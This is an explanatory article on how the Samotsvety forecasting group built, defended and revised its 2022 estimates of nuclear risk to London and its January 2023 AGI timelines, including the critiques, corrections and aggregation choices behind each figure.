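# How the Samotsvety forecasters publicly revised their nuclear and AI forecasts

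## The group and its first nuclear estimate

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters who publish probabilities for events such as a nuclear attack or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Each forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. The group published forecasts on both subjects in 2022 and later replaced them, each time publishing its reasons, which forecasters call a rationale. A rationale lets readers see which change in belief led to a revised forecast.

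Four posts carry the story:

- 10 March 2022: the first nuclear forecast, which Samotsvety (2022) issued two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
- 9 September 2022: forecasts of AI risk, in a post that Samotsvety also put on several forums.
- 3 October 2022: a second nuclear forecast, for which Samotsvety (2022) reconvened after new events in the war.
- January 2023: a revision of the group's AGI timelines, its probabilities that AGI arrives by given years.

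Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety mainly as a team in a forecasting tournament. The name comes from a 1970s Soviet band that Yagudin likes, and the group says on its home page that it is not the band.

### The track record

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology set up the tournament, CSET-Foretell, which was later renamed INFER. It ranked people by a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

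A relative score compares a forecaster's errors with those of others on the same questions, so a negative score means smaller errors than the crowd's. Samotsvety reports on its track-record page that it finished first in 2020 with −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up, and first in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for the platform's "Pro Forecasters". These margins are wide, but a score as large as −3.259 can only be a total over many questions, so the ratio between two teams' scores is not the ratio of their skill.

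Members also have individual scores on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site where lower scores are better. Yagudin has 0.185 against a median of 0.275, Sempere 0.206 against 0.29, and Lifland 0.23 against 0.301. The site adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the scale, so a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.5. The group's fourth place on Insight Prediction, a betting site, deserves less weight than its other results because it came from a single large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

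The blogger Scott Alexander thought the group's tournament wins settled whom to trust, writing "The science has spoken" in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022). The group itself makes a weaker claim, that its record rests mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months. A one-month forecast of nuclear war is similar to those questions in subject and horizon, but a forecast of AGI decades away has a much longer horizon.

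Judging forecasts of rare events is a separate problem, which also affects the nuclear forecast. If one person gives an event a 0.1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores differ by only about one millionth. Good scores on ordinary questions are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can tell one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, and most of the argument over the March estimate was about differences of that size.

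### Combining eight opinions

The group pools its members' forecasts through odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To combine n forecasts, the group multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = O/(1 + O)

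This is the geometric mean of odds. It treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as a move from 1% to 10%, which suits rare events, whereas the highest forecast dominates an ordinary average. Its weakness is that one very low forecast can pull the result down too far. For example, if five forecasters give 0.001%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 20%, their ordinary average is 5.4%, mostly because of the 20% forecast, but their geometric mean of odds is only 0.7% because of the 0.001% forecast. Without the highest and lowest forecasts, the geometric mean of odds is 2.0%. The group used this kind of trimmed aggregate in March.

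The other tool is decomposition, which means splitting an event into steps, estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. If a first flight has a 10% chance of arriving late, and a late arrival carries a 50% chance of missing the connection, the chance of missing it because of a late arrival is 5%. Each step is easier to think about than the whole event, and a critic can dispute one estimate without disputing the others.

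### Twenty-four in a million

The March post was meant to help people in the effective altruism movement decide whether to leave London. The movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, has a hub there. Between 6 and 10 March, eight forecasters estimated the risk of death in the next month from a nuclear explosion in London. Five belonged to the group (Lifland, Yagudin, Sempere, Jonathan Mann and Juan Cambeiro), and the other three were Gregory Lewis, Daniel Filan and a forecaster who goes by @belikewater. They adapted the wording of their question and the steps for answering it from an earlier analysis by Jacob Hilton.

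The trimmed aggregates that Samotsvety published multiply out as follows.

| Step, each given the one before | Probability | Running product, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warfare between NATO and Russia in the next month | 0.067% | 670 |
| A nuclear weapon hits central London | 18% | 121 |
| An informed person cannot get out beforehand | 25% | 30 |
| The explosion kills a person who is still there | 78% | 23.5 |

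The group's headline estimate was 24 micromorts, or 24 one-in-a-million chances of death; the small difference comes from rounding the inputs. For someone with 50 years left to live, that risk reduces life expectancy by about 10 hours. The version in the Forecasting Newsletter's *Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022) added that 10 hours is about 6% of a month's working time. Leaving London would take up more time than that in lost work and hassle, so the group did not recommend it. The group estimated that the risk was 1.5 to 2 times lower in San Francisco and most other major cities.

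The first factor matters most, and two of the forecasters explained how they reached similar figures. Sempere began with Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has not occurred in n years has a 1/(n+2) chance of occurring in the next one. Counting from 1953, that gives 1/71 a year, or about 0.12% a month. He halved this to 0.06%, reasoning that the rule tends to overestimate. Another forecaster, replying to a reader under Samotsvety's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, started from 0.1% in a normal year and multiplied by ten for the crisis, which gives 1% a year, or roughly 0.08% a month. The two methods gave results near 0.067%, which is mildly reassuring, although the halving and the tenfold increase are both judgement calls.

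For the second factor, the group argued that a crisis would be unlikely to escalate to the mass killing of civilians, since each step up offers a chance to stop. Britain also has its own nuclear weapons, so a strike on London would invite harsher retaliation than one on most of northern Europe. The forecasters thought Russia was more likely to use a small tactical weapon on a specific military target while keeping communication with Washington open.

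The eight forecasters' answers ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts, a spread of about a million to one. In expected life lost, that is from a fraction of a second to two days. The aggregate was 3.1 micromorts with every forecast included. Without the extremes it was 24, with a range of 7 to 61. The group said it dropped the outliers because they were so extreme. That is a fair reason, since a forecaster who answers 0.0001 micromorts is claiming to know that the risk is one in ten billion, and nobody has grounds for that much confidence. Still, the choice of formula changed the estimate almost eightfold, about as much as any disagreement about the facts did.

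Because of trimming, a forecaster could revise an estimate without changing the aggregate. This happened after a reader objected to one forecaster's 60% chance that a warhead launched at London would detonate there. The reader wrote that the figure should be well above 95%, because modern warheads are very reliable and London has no missile shield. The forecaster accepted most of this, raised his estimate for the second factor from about 5% to 8–10%, and wished he had modelled interception as a separate step. The aggregate did not change, because his original estimate had been the lowest for that factor and trimming had already removed it. He said that if the other forecasters also raised their estimates by a fifth in response to the comment, the total would go from 24 to about 30.

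### Higher estimates from Hilton and Filan

Hilton's own estimate was about ten times higher. Samotsvety attributed the gap to two differences. Its forecasters put the probability of a nuclear exchange at about a quarter of Hilton's, and the probability of death in London after an exchange at about half of his. The comparison is partly guesswork, because Hilton had forecast the whole crisis and assigned 10% of the risk to the coming week, and the group supposed that he would assign 25% to a month. A reader of the Forecasting Newsletter quoted his figure for nuclear war as 1%, and 25% of that is 0.25%, close to four times Samotsvety's 0.067%.

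Filan took part in the group forecast and also published his own estimate of about 100 micromorts. He began with odds of 135 to 1 against a NATO–Russia nuclear exchange in a normal year and tripled the risk because of the invasion, which gave 45 to 1, or about 0.18% a month. He then multiplied this by a one-quarter chance that London would be hit, a one-half chance of failing to get out and a one-half chance of dying. Most of the difference between his estimate and the group's again comes from the first factor, the probability of a nuclear exchange. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear-policy expert who later reviewed the group's forecast, also gave a higher estimate, about ten times the group's.

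The group commissioned a check from Clay Graubard, who had followed the war more closely. He put the probability of nuclear escalation in Ukraine at 3% and of its spread to NATO at a very uncertain 55%, with a range of 10 to 90%. The group converted these figures to 1.3% a year and called the result "in line" with its own 0.8%. Graubard's range for the spread to NATO was so wide that almost any estimate would have been consistent with his.

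### The argument over the base rate

The sharpest exchange under Samotsvety's forum post began with a reader who thought the monthly chance of nuclear war looked like the figure for an average month in an average year, which March 2022 was not. The reader guessed the estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100.

Yagudin answered with a limit on how far any crisis can raise the risk. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

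P(war | crisis) = P(crisis | war) × P(war) / P(crisis)

where P(war | crisis) is the probability of war given that the crisis has occurred. The term P(crisis | war) is a probability, so it cannot be more than 1. Replace it with 1 and the equation becomes an upper bound:

P(war | crisis) ≤ P(war) / P(crisis)

If a crisis of this kind had a 10% chance beforehand, seeing it happen can multiply the risk of war by ten at most. For a hundredfold rise, the chance of the crisis would have to have been below 1%. Yagudin thought that was too low, given how Russia had already behaved towards Ukraine, and argued that a reasonable forecaster should have put the chance of a significant worsening above 10%.

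Filan's calculation illustrates the rule. He put the chance of a Ukraine-like crisis at about one in ten in a year without nuclear war and about three in ten in a year with one, which gave him a multiplier of three. A commenter objected that the three in ten should be higher because an invasion of Ukraine was one of the likelier ways for a nuclear exchange to start, and Filan agreed. Raising it to certainty would give the maximum multiplier, about ten.

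The reader called it a good argument and dropped the factor of 100, but kept the factor of 10.

The case for keeping it was stronger than the bound suggests. The inequality holds only when "war" and "crisis" refer to the same period, and Yagudin's 10% reads most naturally as a chance over a year or so. If such crises come in one year out of ten and are acute for a single month, any given month has less than a 1% chance of being the acute one, and the same formula allows the risk in that month to be more than a hundred times the average. The forecaster who went from 0.1% to 1% a year had already applied the full tenfold increase, and then divided by twelve as if the danger would stay constant, although the post expected the crisis to become less acute. If half of that year's risk fell in the first month, the estimate for that month would be 0.5%, about seven times the published figure.

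The reader also argued that March 2022 should be compared with the Cuban missile crisis, the fall of the Soviet Union and perhaps half a dozen similar episodes. The reader's analogy was that someone who wants to know whether a flight will be cancelled during a winter storm looks at how often storms cancel flights, not at the rate for all flights. The group thought the situation was much milder than the crises the reader named and considered the invasions of Georgia, Crimea and Afghanistan closer matches. It added that NATO and Russia seemed to have worked out that arming Ukraine was acceptable but a no-fly zone was not.

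The underlying disagreement was about the risk in normal years, as one of the forecasters suspected. The reader found it hard to believe that the chance of nuclear war over the previous 70 years had been less than 50%. Spread evenly, 50% over 70 years is about 1% a year, ten times the 0.1% from which that forecaster had started. Raising both baselines tenfold leaves them a factor of 10 apart, which fully explains the gap between the two estimates. Another commenter countered with the researcher Anders Sandberg's point that if the world has come "close" to nuclear war many times without one, those occasions were probably not so close. This is a reason to lower the reader's figure, but it doesn't show by how much, and neither side had data that could settle a number between 0.1% and 1%.

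### Lifland's second thoughts, and a bet

Lifland at first replied that an error of at least a factor of 10 was plausible but not likely, perhaps 25%, and an error of at least a factor of 100 very unlikely, perhaps 5%. A commenter calculated that if X is the published estimate, these probabilities imply an expected risk of 0.75X + 0.20 × 10X + 0.05 × 100X, or 7.75X. Most of this average comes from the small chance that the estimate is far too low, and someone deciding whether to leave London should use the average.

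Lifland conceded the point and, citing Yagudin's bound, cut the two figures to about 10% and 0.5%. The same arithmetic then gives a little over twice the published estimate, and he said his own number should go up by about that factor. Doubling the 24 micromorts means a loss of about 20 hours of expected life. The headline estimate did not change, and the advice to stay would probably have been the same if it had. But a reader who read only the post would have come away with a best guess, when the more useful number was an average about twice as large.

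The forecasters also offered the reader a bet. If their estimate was 100 times too low, the chance of a NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within the month was 6.7%. They were willing to stake $15,000 against the reader's $1,000 that none would occur. Those stakes break even at 6.25%, so the bet slightly favoured anyone who believed the chance was 6.7%. A bet on catastrophe can work if the person who doubts it will happen pays at the start, because the other party can spend the money beforehand and repay it with interest if no catastrophe occurs. The reader replied that 100 had only ever been an upper bound, and asked about a bet at ten times the group's odds. That bet would have matched their remaining disagreement, but it would have been much less comfortable for the forecasters, who would have had to stake about $150 for every dollar the reader staked.

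Other readers valued the post for the time it saved. One commenter wrote that several very busy people would otherwise have spent at least an hour each on the question, and that the post had given experts something definite to argue with. The commenter recommended paying the authors retroactively through a programme in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, let outside people direct grants. Paying for good work after it is done encourages others to do such work without waiting for a grant. The same commenter believed that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community, had agreed to fund future updates.

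## How the nuclear estimate was reviewed and revised in 2022

On 26 March 2022, sixteen days after the first forecast, *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (Scoblic, 2022) put the monthly risk of death from staying in London at 0.037%, or 370 micromorts. The group had put it at 0.0024%. Scoblic works at the think tank New America and, as a Senate staff member, helped win approval for New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads. Josh Rosenberg, who was working with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, edited the review and showed it to Samotsvety in advance. Rosenberg called the exchange an "adversarial collaboration", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for opponents working together to find out where they disagree.

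### Scoblic's objections

Scoblic would have started the calculation one step earlier, with the chance of a conventional war. He thought conventional fighting would almost certainly come before any nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia. Such fighting at least has a history to reason from, since the two sides have often come close to it and nearly always held back. He estimated a 5% chance that a conventional war would kill at least 100 troops within a year, and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Multiplying the two gives 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month. He based the 25% on his own judgement and the answers of nuclear experts he had asked informally.

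Scoblic also disputed a reason the group had given for optimism. The March post mentioned "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War, but linked to a page about the Washington–Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963. Several arms-control treaties had collapsed in recent years, and he thought the nuclear balance had become less stable.

Scoblic disagreed most with the 18% chance that a nuclear exchange would reach London. It implies an 82% chance that London would be spared even after Russia and NATO had fired nuclear weapons at each other. He considered that very confident, because whether anyone can control escalation once it starts is one of the oldest open questions in nuclear strategy. He thought 50% would be reasonable given how little data there is, then raised his estimate to 65%. His reasons were that a country expecting an attack has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons,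 and that its leaders would have only minutes to decide and would probably be angry. He also quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said of the command's annual exercise, "It ends the same way every time."

Targeting doctrine also supported his figure. London would be in danger even if neither side's plans named civilians, because both list political leaders and command centres as targets, and capitals have many of both. But he wrote that if Russia wanted to keep a war limited, it might hit military sites such as the submarine base at Faslane before central London, which would count against his figure.

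He was pessimistic about evacuation because he pictured people leaving only after nuclear war had begun on the Continent, when the roads would be jammed. For the last step, he had first thought the forecasters meant a single tactical weapon, which he estimated would kill about 8% of the people in central London. He accepted the group's figure of 78% after they explained that they had included larger strategic weapons.

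| Step, each given the one before | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO–Russia nuclear exchange in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| An informed person cannot get out beforehand | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| The explosion kills a person who is still there | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Death in the next month | 0.0024% | 0.037% | about 15 |

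### The group's reply

Yagudin and Sempere replied under the review that two things together explained the gap. The first was evacuation, which they said accounted for a factor of about three. They argued that their readers would leave early, and cited a list of triggers for leaving London drawn up by Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The second was the method of averaging. In 2019, the researcher Luisa Rodríguez had collected estimates of the annual chance of a US–Russian nuclear exchange and taken their arithmetic mean, 0.38%. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.13%, and the group thought that starting from this lower number could account for another factor of 1.5 to 3.

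The evacuation argument holds up. Replacing Scoblic's 70% with the group's 25% lowers his total to about 132 micromorts, still slightly above the highest individual answer in March (112.5).

Averaging does not explain the difference. Scoblic had discussed the 0.38% and said he would raise it to 0.65%, but his calculation uses neither number and instead multiplies 5% by 25%. The exchange step could not contain a threefold difference either, since the two sides' figures for it differ by a factor of only 1.6. If Scoblic used the group's values for both the exchange and evacuation, his total would still be 3.6 times theirs, entirely because he gives a higher chance that London is a target. In a note on the March post, Samotsvety (2022) attributed the difference to evacuation and averaging and called the review "a good sign for us". The group added that some forecasters had moved somewhat on "other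 disagreements", but did not specify which.

Scott Alexander gave a better diagnosis in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). He called the evacuation gap a "fake disagreement" because the two sides had imagined people leaving at different times. He said the real disagreement was over whether a small nuclear war would grow. In *Ukraine Post #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the same steps and arrived at a total between the two sides' totals.

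The group defended its 18% in the same thread. If a nuclear exchange could end as an accident, stay in Ukraine, stay in Europe or spread to cities like London, someone with no other information should give each outcome 25%, not 50%. The prospect of British retaliation, which the group had already cited in March, lowers the figure further. Scoblic replied that the result depends on how the outcomes are listed. Splitting "stays in Ukraine" into one battlefield, one region and the whole country lowers London's share without any new information. He was right, but the same objection applies to his 50%, which comes from a list of two outcomes.

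He accepted that the averaging argument would lower his probability of nuclear war "a bit" and admitted that he had not looked closely at Rodríguez's work. He also agreed that people who followed Wiblin's triggers would have a much better chance of getting out, though he wondered how many would stay away for months. He did not change his view on escalation, and he gave no new total.

A reader also objected that 0.1% seemed absurdly low because false alarms and faulty warning systems could start a war without any conventional fighting. Someone in the thread replied by applying Laplace's rule to a list of 16 nuclear close calls since 1953. The rule gives about a 24% chance of a close call each year and a little under a 6% chance that any given close call ends in a detonation, or roughly a 1.4% chance of a detonation each year. The person who replied then defended a figure ten times lower for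 a normal year, arguing that warning systems have improved. That reason is sensible, but the calculation doesn't show that the reduction should be tenfold.

Somebody also asked Scoblic whether he was avoiding big cities. He said he lived a few blocks from the White House, was staying there, and would happily attend a conference in London. He stayed because he expected conventional fighting to give warning first. His own estimate of 370 micromorts still looks like a strong reason to leave. If he had 50 years left to live, as the March post assumed, it would mean an expected loss of about 160 hours of life, close to a full month's work. But he noted that the estimate was a monthly average, and that the risk was low at the time and would be much higher once NATO and Russian troops were shooting at each other. Knowing what to watch for is therefore more useful than the average to someone deciding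 whether to move.

### The October forecast

By the autumn, Ukraine was retaking territory, and Putin had ordered a partial mobilisation and declared the annexation of four Ukrainian regions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that US intelligence saw a 50% chance of Putin ordering a tactical nuclear strike if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson.

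On 3 October, Samotsvety (2022) published a new forecast with a new first step, Russian use of a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasters answered each question over one month and over one year.

| Step, each given the one before | Each within a month | Each within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 9.6% |
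| A nuclear weapon hits London | 14% | 23% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.36% |

A Londoner would hear about the new first step if it happened, so the group could give a simple rule, which was to leave major cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The group estimated that this would multiply the risk by about ten. The figures in its own table give a factor of nearly twenty, because the first step would go from 5.3% to certain, leaving a risk of 2.5% × 14%, or 0.36%. Under the March assumptions about deaths and remaining years of life, anyone who stayed after that would lose about 1,200 hours in expectation. The group guessed that, until then, people who stayed would lose between 2 and 300 hours over one to three months, and that most readers would lose more by moving.

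The group's October figures did not move towards Scoblic's view on the question that had divided them. The group put the chance of a strike on London at 18% in March and 14% in October, or 23% over the longer period. The October post does not discuss Scoblic's argument about escalation.

The later update contains far more reasoning than the March post, because the group had responded to earlier feedback by asking the forecasters for their main reasons. Those who saw more danger wrote that Putin's gambles had gone badly, that he might lose power if the war dragged on, and that he had promised to defend the annexed land with everything he had. One forecaster recalled a post-mortem in which superforecasters examined why they had failed to foresee the invasion. They had relied too heavily on base rates and underestimated Putin's appetite for risk, and the forecaster did not want to repeat the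 mistake. Sempere added that a former senior US official had earlier told him there was a 20% chance of Russian nuclear use by the end of the year. Sempere had thought this too high, and now regretted not deferring more.

Forecasters countered that Ukraine had already crossed stated Russian red lines, with raids into Belgorod and strikes on Crimea, without a nuclear response. Troops spread along a front of about 1,000 kilometres offer few good targets. Using a nuclear weapon would alienate neutral countries, above all India, and frighten the Russian elite.

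One forecaster cited a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open that forecasts shouldn't go below 5% when a decision depends on one person. The rule guards against overconfidence, because outsiders cannot see such a person's constraints or most of their incentives. But the rule has no time period, and a 5% chance every month would amount to 46% over a year, far above the group's 16%. The forecasters evidently expected the danger to be concentrated in the coming weeks, since 5.3% is about a third of the year's total.

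The group did not attach names to the probabilities or match them to the comments, and one reader asked it to number them next time. Of the seven people the group thanked for forecasts, only Mann, Yagudin, Sempere and @belikewater had taken part in March. Some of the difference between the two estimates may therefore come from the change in forecasters, but readers cannot tell how much without names.

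### Seven answers and a correction

The seven answers for the probability of Russian nuclear use within a month were 27%, 4%, 2%, 0.1%, 9%, 8% and 7%. Dropping the highest and lowest, as in March, leaves odds of 0.0204, 0.0417, 0.0753, 0.0870 and 0.0989. Their geometric mean is 0.0560, which corresponds to a probability of 5.3%. Using all seven answers would have given 4.0%, so trimming mattered much less than in March.

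The group first published higher figures. A reader who redid the calculation got 5.3% where the post had 8.6%, and suspected that the one-year figure, then 23%, was also too high. The author replied that he had left out the last estimate, and he corrected the post on 4 October. The correction lowered the estimated chance of a strike on London from 0.055% to 0.02%, according to comments preserved in a copy of the Samotsvety post. This cut the London figure by a factor of almost three, a larger change than the 1.6-fold increase from March's 0.012% to the corrected figure.

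The author's explanation cannot fully account for the 8.6% figure. Leaving out the last answer, 7%, gives 4.9%, and leaving out any other single answer gives between 4.6% and 6.7%, so there must have been another error. Readers can still check the corrected figure because the group published every answer.

### Four forecasters out of seven

Another reader used the printed answers to test whether each forecaster's numbers fitted together.

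- **Outliers.** Was any answer more than a hundred times away, in odds, from the nearest other answer? One forecaster gave 0.001% to the conflict spreading beyond Ukraine within a year, when the next lowest answer was 1.5%. Another gave 99.85% to a strike on London, when the next highest was 50%.
- **Months and years.** If the conflict did spread within a year of first use, how likely was it to do so in the first month? Two forecasters' answers implied less than 10%, although a nuclear crisis would probably move fast.
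- **Direct and multiplied.** The group had also asked outright for the chance of a strike on London in October. That should come out close to the product of a forecaster's three steps, but for four people it was between 8 and 48 times higher.

Three forecasters passed every test, and the other four each failed at least two. The reader concluded that the mathematics mostly filtered out answers that people had not thought through.

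One author called this a drawback of working quickly, as an emergency response team would, and was not very worried because the aggregate leaves out the extremes. Another defended some of the odd answers. He said that everyone might rush to negotiate after a first nuclear strike, which would make the first month calmer than it sounds, and that he had sometimes been right when his forecasts were far from the consensus. But he agreed that the group should have checked the numbers and discussed them beforehand.

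Trimming was less of a safeguard than the first reply suggested. It removed the two extreme outliers but kept the low one-month answers from the forecasters who had failed the month-and-year test. Multiplying each person's three steps gives 0.054%, 0.18% and 1.6% for the three consistent forecasters, and less than 0.005% for each of the four others. The published 0.02% is lower than all three of the consistent forecasters' estimates. Pooling only those three gives about 0.25%, thirteen times the published figure. Three people are a small sample, and consistent answers can still be wrong, but the inconsistent answers all lowered the estimate.

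### Did the risk double?

The group described the change from 0.012% in March to 0.02% in October as roughly a doubling, but the two figures cover different periods. The March figure was for a nuclear exchange in the coming month. In October, the group gave each step its own month, starting when the previous step happened, so the last step could come up to three months after the forecast. Three months at March's rate would be 0.036%, and by that comparison the risk had fallen.

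That comparison isn't fair either, because October's product leaves out any war that doesn't begin with a Russian strike in Ukraine during the first month. The group separately estimated the chance of a strike on London in October without a Russian strike in Ukraine at 0.006%, almost a third of the headline estimate.

The forecasters directly estimated the chance of a strike on London in October by any route, which is the closest match to the March question. Their aggregate was 0.066%, more than five times the March figure. Sempere put more trust in the 0.019% calculated by multiplication, and a roughly threefold gap did not surprise him for events this unlikely. He also thought the multiplied number should have been the larger one, since it allowed more time. His choice is defensible because people are poor at judging tiny probabilities directly. But the published answers support anything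 from a fall by half to a fivefold rise, so "about double" depends on the method.

### Later forecasts that October

The Swift Centre, another forecasting group, gave a lower figure two weeks later. In UnHerd (2022), its forecasters gave a 9% chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe by 30 April 2023, with individual estimates ranging from 5% to 20%. Spread evenly, that is about 1.3% for each 30 days, a quarter of Samotsvety's 5.3%. They also estimated that the monthly risk would rise to 5.1% if Ukraine recaptured Melitopol and to 5.5% if it recaptured Chaplynka, near Crimea, but would fall to 1.2% if Russia lost all of Donetsk and Luhansk, because by then a nuclear strike would no longer help.

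The Swift Centre cut its forecast from 9% to 4% about three weeks after first making it. Its paper *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* explains that Russia had shown its commitment to conventional weapons by mobilising new troops and bombarding Ukraine's power supply. The centre's forecasters were more worried than Samotsvety about what would follow a first strike. They gave 11% to an American nuclear strike on Russia within 90 days, whereas Samotsvety had given 2.5% to any spread beyond Ukraine within a month and 9.6% within a year. The two groups shared about two forecasters, so their estimates were not fully independent.

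At least one other forecast was close to Samotsvety's 5.3%, however. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022), a crowd of 129 people put the chance of a Russian nuclear test or attack between 6 October and 6 November at 7.71%, though counting tests as well as attacks made a yes more likely.

On 19 October Samotsvety added a note that its numbers seemed a bit out of date and referred readers to the Swift Centre. The author had asked a few more forecasters, whose estimates were lower than the original aggregate, but he did not publish a new figure because they had answered at different times. In the Forecasting Newsletter (2022) for October, Sempere wrote that the probability since then "seems much lower", without giving a figure.

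### In the press

According to the excerpt on Samotsvety's *Media mentions* page, WIRED reported the October estimate of the chance of a strike on London as about 0.02% over three months and warned that the March forecast had covered only one month. The magazine also printed Sempere's estimate of 40 micromorts for a Londoner. The October strike estimate gives that figure if the chance of failing to get out is 25%, as in the March forecast. With 50%, the default in the October post's calculator, the result would be 78 micromorts.

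A CNN opinion piece in June had made a worse error. In it, Scoblic and Mandel (2022) wrote that a group of forecasters gave a 0.8% chance of a Russian nuclear attack on London before February 2023. The 0.8% was the group's yearly figure for any nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia that killed at least one person. Multiplying it by 18%, the group's estimate of the chance that such an exchange would hit London, gives 0.14%. Scoblic had reported both numbers correctly in his own review three months before the CNN piece. Samotsvety corrects the error in a footnote on its page.

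Samotsvety misquoted Scoblic in return. In its October post, the group listed him as giving a 5% chance to a NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a month, and 3.2% to a strike on London. His 5% was for a conventional war within a year. His monthly figure for a nuclear exchange was 0.10%, which makes the risk to London 0.07%, so the post overstated it by a factor of nearly 50. The error makes the group seem to disagree with Scoblic about everything, when most of the gap between its 0.02% and his 0.07% came from one step.

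Samotsvety estimated a 16% chance that a single nuclear weapon would be used in Ukraine within a year, and a 1.6% chance that nuclear conflict would spread any further. The Epoch Times quoted the 16% in an article about a physicist who saw a one in six chance of worldwide nuclear war. The two figures are nearly equal, but they don't confirm each other because they are for different events.

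## The January 2023 revision of the AGI timelines

Samotsvety began publishing AI forecasts between its two nuclear forecasts of 2022. Lifland had reviewed the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and mentioned that almost all of his fellow forecasters gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070. A reader asked for the group's numbers, and the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, separately asked for AGI forecasts. Lifland surveyed the group and published the answers on 9 September.

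### The September baseline

Eleven forecasters answered, and Samotsvety trimmed and pooled their answers as it had in March. This gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. The answers ranged from 10% to 70% for the next 20 years and from 45% to 80% for 2100. Under the FTX Foundation's definition, AGI arrives when AI changes the world as profoundly, "in economic terms or otherwise", as it would if cheap AI could fully replace human labour.

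Lifland published no reasons with these forecasts because the forecasters had no time to write any. He instead referred readers to his book review, where he had explained his own similar forecasts.

Many people in the effective altruism movement worry about AI, so he checked for bias by calculating a separate aggregate for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined Samotsvety. They gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years and a 77% chance by 2100, close to the full group's figures. But they gave a 14% chance that AI with goals of its own would take over by 2100, compared with the full group's 25%.

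That 25% surprised one reader, who had seen a figure of 2 to 2.5% for AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Lifland had little trust in Metaculus's AI forecasts. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI there had done as much reading as his colleagues, who had spent several weekly meetings on a long report about AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. But he warned readers not to overestimate how precise his group's numbers were.

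Another reader asked what AI researchers would have to believe to move the forecast by ten percentage points. Yagudin answered that the group would also consider the researchers' reasons, and that new findings about scaling laws, which relate an AI model's performance to its size, data and computing power, could move the forecast that much. Four months later it moved by more than ten points, but the group cited no such finding.

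### Eight forecasts in January

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked Samotsvety for new figures to include in a review of timelines. The forecasters met on 21 January 2023. Three days later, Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) published eight individual forecasts and their averages in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. The forecasts are sorted here by the year in which each forecaster's probability reaches 50%.

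| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | none |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | none |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
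| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

The mean year by which the forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance is 2041, but six of the eight chose a year before 2040. The forecasts of 2050 and 2060 pull the mean later, so the median of 2038 describes the typical forecaster better.

The published mean 90% year, 2164, leaves out F1 and F6. They named no year because they put the chance that AGI ever arrives at only 80 to 90%, since some other catastrophe might come first. If their answers are counted as later than any date, the median for all eight forecasters is about 2225.

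The revision also gives "confidence intervals", which measure how much the eight forecasters differ from one another. Each interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of their mean answer. For the 90% year, this formula gives an interval that starts in 2008, fifteen years before the group met. The 95% interval for the 50% year runs from 2024 to 2059, but that does not mean a 95% chance that AGI arrives between those dates. The forecasters' uncertainty about AGI itself is far wider, with an average 10% year of 2026 and an average 90% year of 2164.

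Publishing the individual forecasts lets readers check whether they make sense, as with the October nuclear answers. F1 gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028, 39% by 2030 and 50% by 2034. The probability rises 29 percentage points in about two years and only 11 in the next four, which is strange unless F1 had a specific reason to expect a breakthrough around 2029.

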